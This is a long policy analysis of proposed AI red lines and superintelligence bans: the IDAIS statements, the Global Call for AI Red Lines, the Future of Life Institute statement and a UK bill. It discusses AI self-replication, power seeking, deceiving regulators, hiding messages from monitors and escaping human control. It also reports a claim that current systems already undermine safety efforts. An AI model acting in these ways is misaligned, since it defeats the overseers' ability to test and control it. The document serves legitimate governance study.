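# AI red lines and superintelligence bans: defining, measuring and enforcing them

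## What the three demands say

In AI policy a red line is a limit that an AI system or its developer must never cross, whatever the benefit. In several prominent appeals since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments to draw such lines. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demanded a ban on superintelligence.

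All three appeals are easier to understand than to apply. Most people understand what it would mean for an AI system to help a terrorist build a biological weapon. But an official deciding whether a particular model may go on sale next month also needs to know how much help is too much, what to compare it with, who runs the test, and what happens if the tester and the company disagree.

A city that wants no diner to fall ill can forbid restaurants to make anyone ill, or it can order them to keep their refrigerators at 5 °C or below. The ban on illness is an outcome-defined demand, which forbids a result without specifying which activities must stop. The temperature rule is an input-defined demand, which limits something an inspector can measure before anyone has eaten. But temperature is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for safety, since food from a cold refrigerator can still carry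 a virus from the cook's hands, and food at 7 °C mostly harms nobody. The ban on illness targets the harm itself, but the inspector may learn of a breach only from the hospital. The AI appeals mostly forbid outcomes, whereas campaigners for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s asked for limits on inputs, in the form of warheads and missiles that somebody could count.

The demands also mix capabilities with propensities, which testers keep apart. A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries to get it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted in ordinary use. A model that can write working malicious code may never do so for an ordinary user, and a model that often tries to mislead people may not be skilled enough to succeed. The appeals are chiefly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, which may come after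 them and would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both legislators and campaigners have defined superintelligence in several ways.

### Five lines from Beijing

IDAIS began in October 2023, when Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened a meeting near Oxford with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants already wanted AI systems to be shut down if they crossed certain red lines, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. But participants did not name any specific red lines until the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted that meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI.

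On its website IDAIS tags 25 people as signatories of the Beijing text. They include Bengio, Yao, Russell, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody on the list has an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. What they signed, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five lines, which the signatories called a "non-exhaustive list":

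- Autonomous replication or improvement. A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking. A system must not take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development. A system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
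- Cyberattacks. A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. A system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities, so a system crosses them if it can do these things, even if it never does. The line on power seeking forbids conduct. The weapons line depends on what specialists call uplift, the difference between what people can design with the system and what they could design without it. Within a week the organisers had blurred the distinction between capability and conduct. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), turned the power-seeking line into a ban on developing systems that "can"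 seek power. That would forbid much more, since almost any competent agent could take steps to increase its influence if told to.

The meaning of the lines also depends heavily on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", but the signatories attached no figure or test to any of them. The deception line is special because it protects the means of checking the others. A regulator who tests a model for dangerous abilities learns little if the model can reliably hide them.

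Besides its five red lines, the Beijing text called on governments to immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). A compute threshold limits what goes into a system, while the red lines concern outcomes. The signatories gave no number for this threshold. They also wanted national regulators to adopt requirements that match across borders, and access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. Developers would bear the burden of proof and have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They might do this through rigorous empirical evaluations (structured tests of a system's capabilities or behaviour), quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also said that companies and government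 funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

This programme sets no calendar date. The scientists asked for methods to operationalize the lines, that is, to turn the general wording into tests that different people would apply with the same result, and they wanted these methods before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines. But somebody would need those same methods to see the risk coming.

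On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI. This is the hosts' description of a private meeting, and no government signed anything.

### What developers would have to show

At later meetings the scientists left the five lines largely unchanged and worked on the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice that September, says frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that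 the system is safe enough for a stated use. The signatories wanted safety cases to be quantitative and strong enough to convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release. A state could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

The Venice text is stricter than the Beijing one about testing. Under the Beijing text, rigorous testing was one way a developer could meet its burden. Six months later the signatories, who now included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot by itself guarantee the safety of advanced systems. They also conceded that scientists still had to build further consensus on the red lines.

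At the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai text, so this is a participant's reading, but the wording supports it.) If the Shanghai signatories were right, the time the Beijing scientists had hoped to have for preparing their tests was already running out. The Shanghai participants again asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, with evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. They also asked for "Global Verifiable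 Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification (how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement). This emphasis on actions differs from the Beijing statement, where three of the five lines concerned what a system is able to do.

A fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt with more immediate dangers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that biological misuse would soon follow.

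### A deadline without a list

The Global Call reached a wider public than the scientists' dialogues had. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and CHAI organised it with 20 partner organisations. Its signatories at launch included more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, with nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates among them, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals, over 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Unlike the Beijing list, it includes senior people from leading Western developers,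 such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the lines to be clear and verifiable, and to build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. They leave open what the lines should be. In the FAQ on the call's website, the organisers explain that they endorse no specific line and that the definitions will have to come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

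The organisers sort their examples into uses and behaviours. Uses are what people do with AI, such as handing nuclear launch authority to a machine, running mass surveillance or social scoring, or letting a chatbot pass as a human. The behaviours include self-replication without human authorisation, help with weapons of mass destruction, and continued operation when people have lost control of a system and cannot immediately switch it off. The organisers define "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities. The Beijing press release had a similar confusion over power seeking.

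The examples also differ a great deal in how close they are to a workable rule. Whether a state has delegated the decision to launch a nuclear weapon is a question about its chain of command. One of the cyber examples covers the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", so establishing a breach would require measuring the speed of both the attacks and the patching. The organisers held six workshops with officials, company researchers and civil society, and report that the same six risk areas came up independently at each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is decent evidence of agreement on subjects, but the workshops did not produce agreement on wording, which is harder to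 get.

For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Their timetable is more modest than the headline demand. By the end of 2026 they aim to have either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement in which willing states launch talks on a binding treaty. Either would be a first step towards an agreement, with the operational lines and enforcement left for later. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

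### A ban with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. Scientists would have to broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public would have to strongly support developing it. The signatories don't specify how to establish that either condition has been met.

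The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wrote the statement and launched it on 22 October 2025. The first signatories were an unusually varied group that included Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. By that evening the institute counted over 15,000, and the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, soon reported more than 50,000. Later totals conflict. The statement's own site has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's general list of open letters gives 134,015. The figure on the statement's own site is the safer one. Neither total is meaningfully comparable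 with the 300 or so names behind the Global Call, because its organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", while the institute asked anyone who agreed to sign and share.

The sentence itself doesn't define superintelligence, but in the preamble the institute says many AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks, but lost to ordinary people at the rest, would meet the press release's definition but not fit the preamble's description.

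The word "development" creates a harder problem. The signatories want the prohibition to apply before a superintelligence exists, so enforcers would have no finished system to test and would have to predict its abilities from a training run or a research programme. The signatories also don't say who would enforce the prohibition.

They disagree on what kind of measure they are asking for. In the same release Russell, who signed, denies that the statement is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety described it as a moratorium in its newsletter, and contrasted it with the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a specific policy on a clear time frame, a pause in AI training. The policy writer Dean Ball was among those who immediately objected that the statement gives no details of how a moratorium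 would work.

| Demand | What it forbids | Who must act | By when | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, deception | Governments, through registration, common rules and audits; developers, who carry the burden of proof | No date; registration "immediately", tests before a meaningful risk of crossing | The size of "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently"; the registration thresholds; how much proof is enough |
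| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | "Universally unacceptable risks", with examples but no fixed list | Governments, by international agreement | End of 2026 | The lines themselves; the tests for them; the body that would verify compliance |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | The development of superintelligence | Nobody by name | No date; the ban lasts until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Which work counts as development; how to recognise superintelligence in advance; how to measure consensus and buy-in |

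## Choosing what a red line forbids

A government that wants to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon could punish people who use AI for that purpose. It could require AI systems to refuse such requests, or ban any system that has the necessary knowledge, whether or not it would share it. It could also test how much better people do with a system than without it, and forbid systems that make a large difference, or cap how much a new system may raise the probability of an attack. These five rules require different evidence and hold different people responsible.

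| What the line forbids | As a rule on biological weapons | Evidence of a breach | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Nobody may use AI to develop one | A person's conduct and intent: chat logs, purchases, equipment | The user, or whoever deployed the system for that purpose |
| A behaviour | No system may give working instructions to an unauthorised person | Something the system did, in service or in a test | Mainly the developer |
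| A capability | No system may be able to produce such instructions | The best performance testers can draw out of it | The developer, before anyone has misused the system |
| Uplift | No system may substantially increase anyone's ability to design one | A controlled comparison of people with and without the system | The developer, though the result also depends on what other tools people have |
| A level of risk | No release may raise the yearly probability of an attack by more than a set amount | An estimate that combines the system's abilities with the number of likely attackers and the state of defences | The developer who makes the estimate and the regulator who accepts it |

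The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. Red lines on uses constrain people, so the law enforces them mostly through penalties after a violation. Because red lines on behaviours constrain a technology, regulators can also impose design requirements in advance, as they do for aircraft. A forbidden behaviour stays forbidden even when it would serve a legitimate request, so an AI agent must not, for example, spy on people through their webcams to help with a user's legitimate task.

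Governments have mostly chosen to forbid uses of AI rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". This is partly because four in five of the enforcing bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI and already supervised the businesses that deploy or buy such systems. But some abilities are fixed well before a system is used. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A law that applies only to users comes into play after the images exist, and that delay is worse still when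 the harm is a pandemic.

### Judgements inside the Beijing lines

The five IDAIS red lines fall into three of these categories. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities ("should be able to"), and the line on power seeking forbids behaviour ("take actions"). The line on weapons forbids uplift, but the signatories didn't state the baseline for measuring it. None of the five forbids a use or sets a level of risk.

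Two of the lines don't fit this sorting neatly. The cyber line covers attacks "resulting in serious financial losses", but the same attack can ruin a company without backups and do little harm to one that has them, so a tester would have to assume a victim. The weapons line also forbids AI systems from violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, although these are treaties between states.

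The hardest judgements are in the qualifying words. In the line on power seeking, "unduly" separates ordinary competence from something sinister, and it is difficult to replace. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the Global Call, first raises awkward cases, such as a persuasive answer to a user's question or an agent that acquires more computing power for a harmless task. It then tries to replace "unduly" by defining the forbidden act as one that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is closer to something a tester could measure, but the tester would still have to judge what counts as "substantially". The new wording would also catch a research assistant that downloads a large database because its user needs one. The essay's other suggestion, a list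 of special cases, looks more practical. A regulator could name particular acts, such as renting servers or obtaining passwords without permission, and add to the list as new cases came up.

"Substantially" also needs a baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether regulators should compare a world with the new system to a world with no AI or to one that already has today's systems, and whether the developer's own earlier models count. The choice can decide whether a model crosses the line. Suppose a regulator treats a rise of ten percentage points in a novice's chance of success as substantial, and a company releases three models, each adding six points to the one before. If the regulator compares each model with its predecessor, the company never crosses the line, although the novice's chance has risen by 18 points. Koessler and colleagues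 warn of a similar problem between competitors. If companies may include the systems they expect rivals to release in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also want regulators to express increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Somebody has to decide whose approval counts, and for how long, under the replication line's phrase "without explicit human approval", even though it looks more factual. An engineer might approve every copy, or tick a box once during setup that allows the system to "scale as needed". Experts who discussed military AI at a London meeting in December 2025 worried about "rubber-stamping", where a person approves whatever the machine proposes without real review. An inspector would find this very hard to tell from genuine control. The replication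 line also requires human assistance, and it covers the building of successors. If an engineer asks an AI agent to design and train its successor and then leaves it to work alone, the approval is explicit, but it is hard to say whether anyone assisted.

### One line written three ways

For an AI model, replication means copying its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, to another computer and running it there. A use ban might forbid anyone from directing an AI system to copy itself without a licence. The World Economic Forum list by Russell and his colleagues includes a behaviour ban, under which systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The examples from the Global Call for AI Red Lines include a capability ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating" without explicit human authorisation. Five imaginary cases show how much these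 rules differ.

| Case | Use ban | Behaviour ban | Capability ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal orders a downloaded model to spread across hacked computers, and it does | Applies, to the criminal | Applies only if a system that follows orders is acting "autonomously" | Applies |
| An agent told to keep a website running copies itself to a second server on its own initiative | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
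| A model copies itself in a laboratory test but has never done so in service | Does not apply | Applies only if the rule covers tests | Applies |
| A model could copy itself, but it refuses every request and has never tried | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| An engineer copies a model's files to a backup server by hand | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply, unless the model could have done it alone |

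A ban on instructing an AI to copy itself would miss an agent that does so unasked, which is the case that most worries people who fear losing control of AI. A ban on AI that is able to copy itself would cover that agent, but also models that have never done so. It may cover many models, because agents that do software work routinely copy files and start programs. Researchers have already tested models for self-replication.

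A capable model often can't copy itself because it lacks access, for example to its own weights or to an account for renting a server. What the capability ban forbids therefore depends on what counts as the "system". If the word means the model alone, the developer can't comply by tightening access controls. If it means the model together with its permissions and safeguards, the same model could be lawful in one data centre and unlawful in another. The wording about human authorisation raises the same question, because a model that can copy itself with permission can generally do so without it, unless something outside the model, such as a digital key held by a member of staff, prevents it.

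For replication, the behaviour ban seems the best of the three, provided it covers tests and comes with a duty to install such locks. The capability to replicate is more useful as an early warning than as the thing to ban. The IDAIS signatories moved towards this approach in Venice with their early-warning thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, co-written with Concordia AI, also pairs its red lines with early-warning indicators, including for self-replication.

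### What makes a good line

Russell's case for red lines begins with the difficulty of defining safety. A general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what "safe" means, he told reporters in remarks that China Daily published, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want it to do. He and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum want a line to have three properties:

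- Clarity. The forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability. A violation is a severe harm, and society plainly regards it as one.
- Universality. The line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

They add that compliance should be hard, because a rule that developers could satisfy by adding a simple filter to the system's output would do nothing to advance safety engineering. The red line is partly meant to force that advance. Developers who must guarantee that a system never breaks into computers will have to learn how to guarantee things about its behaviour in general.

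The group tried the criteria on nine candidates, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human and giving advice on weapons of mass destruction, and admitted that several do not fully meet them. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, as do the categories of people that discrimination law protects.

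The behaviours that are easiest to define are often not the most obviously unacceptable ones. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, but few people would be outraged to learn that a program had copied itself to a second server. Everyone is against helping a terrorist make a weapon, but the group found that line hard to define. A drafter can make such a line clearer by forbidding a measurable step on the way to the harm, though this also forbids some harmless things. The essay on the OECD site describes a more gradual method, in which policymakers and experts first identify what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. Courts develop vague legal standards in much the same way, but they usually have years to do it.

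AI researchers disagree about whether regulatory red lines are worth drawing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that carries out AI research. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group split over red lines. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" when a system crosses it, so the sceptics were not just objecting to absolute bans. The sample is small, though, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

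### Candidates from the Athens Roundtable

The London meeting that discussed rubber-stamping was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and government safety institutes, discussed which red lines to draw. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the proposals that had notable support, though not full consensus.

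Participants proposed some use bans, under which AI should not decide criminal sentences, monitor people for their political beliefs, or select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. They also proposed capability bans. No system should be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself, no publicly deployed system should be able to generate child sexual abuse material, and nobody should deploy models that can hide messages in ordinary-looking output. Systems with "superhuman persuasion" should be kept off the market if they could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users. For weapons, participants proposed a behaviour ban, under which systems must not produce responses that help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They suggested enforcing it by, for example, blocking any formula, molecular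 structure or protein sequence that someone could use to make such a weapon. A filter that broad would probably hinder vaccine research too.

Two of the proposals for keeping control of AI come closer to rules that an inspector could check. The first would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial and cloud services. An inspector can look up a system's permissions without knowing its intentions, but participants noted that a capable model might get around the restriction by finding a security hole or persuading a person to act for it. The second would ban systems from updating their own weights in real time, so that they cannot improve faster than people can monitor them. This rule is clear enough to check, but it would also cover modest programs that keep learning from new data, and it would miss an AI agent that trains a more capable successor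 in a separate, conventional training run. Participants noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, and that any threshold will look arbitrary because the process is continuous.

For manipulation, The Future Society recommends uplift studies with three arms: people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. These studies would give "substantially" a measured value, but they are less suited to psychological damage, which varies from person to person and often appears late. Several participants feared that regulators will never act on such damage if they wait for the "quantifiable evidence" companies ask for.

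### Thresholds for capability and for risk

Developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards before continuing. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

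Other industries already use such figures. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. But regulators' limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

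A risk threshold applies directly to what people care about, the harm a model is likely to cause. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack may matter little if few criminals can get access to it and defences are good, but a capability threshold ignores both factors. A risk threshold also lets a regulator hold very different dangers to the same standard, for instance by counting expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons. But risk is hard to estimate, because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers understand poorly how AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the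 risk at different stages of an attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it, so that nobody can steer the total.

They therefore recommend using risk and capability thresholds together. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then trace the ways a model could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on tests of whether a model has reached it. The risk estimates help set the threshold but do not fully determine it, at least until the estimates improve.

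This is sensible engineering, but it is not quite a red line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in themselves. A risk threshold instead reflects a trade-off, and Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher one where the technology's benefits are greater. A company that crosses a capability threshold usually has to add protections but can then continue. Campaigners may dislike weighing risks against benefits, but they can't avoid it entirely. If a red line contains the word "substantially", somebody has to choose a number, and the system's benefits are bound to come up when they do.

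### Proof that nobody can yet give

In a statement to the US Senate, Russell put the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing text does, and he sets a high standard for that proof. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he said the only option is provably beneficial AI, with formal mathematical guarantees, unless people prefer the "DUNE option" of having no computers at all.

The essay on the OECD site contains the fullest version of this argument. Once policymakers have defined a line precisely, developers must show that their systems will not cross it, even if nobody yet knows how. For many current systems based on large language models, the essay concedes that "probably they cannot". The systems' internal workings are too opaque for anyone to predict their behavior confidently. They also learn by imitating people, who do many things that a red line would forbid. And a low average error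 rate offers little protection when hostile users deliberately search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards. The essay does not treat these problems as reasons to relax the rule. It compares AI developers to a company that wants to run a nuclear plant, which must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure whether or not it knows how to design such a plant. The essay argues that the required level of safety should likewise depend on what humanity needs, and that developers who can't meet it should rethink their designs.

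The argument is consistent, but a regulator who applied it strictly would have to keep many of today's most useful models off the market. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because nuclear regulators tell operators what probability of failure they will accept, while most of the proposed AI red lines include no such figure. Without one, a developer can't know when the proof is complete, and a regulator could accept or reject any evidence.

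A common objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have more uses than anyone can foresee, so developers should not have to answer for those uses. This objection is especially hard to answer for red lines that forbid capabilities, because many dangerous skills are also useful. A model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help someone find new poisons, and no developer selling it for drug discovery can show that it lacks the skill to find poisons.

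Koessler and colleagues accept that the objection is valid but answer that the law routinely deals with this problem. In criminal cases and suits for damages, courts ask both whether someone's action contributed to a harm and whether the harm is of a kind for which that person should be held responsible. Regulators can likewise specify which effects count, according to how bad the harm would be and whether someone could still prevent it later. On this view, the case for holding the developer responsible is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no other company stands between the developer and the user, which can be true of biological weapons but probably isn't true of a clumsy phishing email.

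A behaviour line weakens the objection further, since the developer no longer has to prove that the model lacks chemical knowledge. The model may contain the information needed to make a poison as long as it never gives usable instructions to an unauthorised person. This requirement is more reasonable but still demanding, because the developer has to show that the refusals will hold against every user who tries to get around them.

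## Writing a superintelligence ban into law

A criminal ban on superintelligence has to define it, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* didn't need to do because it carried no legal penalties. In September 2026, politicians in London and Washington put forward bills containing such a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The British bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the state, while the American one mostly compares it with human minds. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, contains another definition but uses it for research and planning rather than for a ban. The choice of definition could determine whether building a given model is a serious crime or legal.

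### A system that could defeat the state

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back it. ControlAI published its full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, before Sobel presented the bill, so Parliament's version may differ in detail.

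Under the draft, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition contains nothing about intelligence, cognitive tasks or human-level performance. This fits Sobel's argument for the bill. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called superintelligence a national security threat and described the events of recent months as an "early warning shot".

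The five verbs cover very different feats. Neutralising the army would take something close to a war, whereas burglars routinely circumvent the police. The draft therefore relies mostly on the words "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" to separate the two kinds of case. It also leaves open whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. The system doesn't have to act on its own, so a hacking tool that a hostile government directs at British police databases could qualify, even though people wouldn't ordinarily call it superintelligent.

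Sobel and ControlAI have used a stricter definition in a separate "kill switch" amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the text, which defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The hacking tool would not meet this definition, because people direct it. If Parliament passed both texts unchanged, British law would define superintelligence in two different ways.

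The draft binds the Crown, so the ban also applies to the government. A Ministry of Defence laboratory that built a system able to defeat a foreign army could break the law if the system could also defeat the British one.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

No regulator can safely test whether a system could overcome the armed forces, so the draft also regulates precursors, which are resources, skills and research aims that ControlAI thinks lead towards superintelligence. The home secretary must name some of them in regulations and may add others later.

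| Precursor | What it covers at first | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips and devices built mainly for AI | Designated suppliers record who gets how much and for what known purpose, and report their total capacity; every supplier must report suspected offences | A civil penalty; two years in prison for deliberately concealing information |
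| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Developers take prescribed precautions against material improvements | A fine that ministers set later; life in prison if someone improves a skill on purpose |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally carry it out | Life in prison |

A system has one of the four skills only if it can use that skill independently. It still counts as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people only supply access or carry out the system's instructions. Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks. Manipulation means getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. It excludes opinions and other conduct that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights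 protects as free expression, so a system could be extremely good at changing people's political views without having this skill.

The draft defines the other two skills broadly. A system can acquire money if it can obtain enough to pay for infrastructure, services, staff "or other resources". There is no minimum sum, so an agent that earns a few pounds a month and uses it to rent a small server arguably qualifies. Dangerous technology includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm, provided they present a substantial risk to public safety or national security. Many existing systems probably have some of these skills in a weak form, but that alone is not an offence because the draft restricts improvements in the skills rather than possession of them.

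The precautions would require developers to filter out training data likely to improve the skills, and to make sure that training doesn't reward the behaviour. Developers would also have to manage harmless abilities that carry over to a precursor skill. This is likely to be the hardest duty, because a model that gets better at finding errors in software usually gets better at exploiting them too. Before imposing any precautions, the home secretary must show Parliament which threats they address, how each would reduce the risk, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary must then review this assessment at least every six months.

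Automated AI research is the only accelerant named so far. The draft describes it as aiming to enable AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research, from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore leave nearly all of the research to AI as long as an employee approved each stage beforehand. That approval could become the rubber-stamping that worried the experts at the Athens Roundtable. In the section on skills, ControlAI specifies that perfunctory involvement doesn't count, but the section on automated research has no equivalent wording.

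### Intent, recklessness and presumed risk

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel had already proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The draft makes that pursuit an offence, so a prosecutor can act before anyone has built a superintelligence. There are two main ways to commit the development offence.

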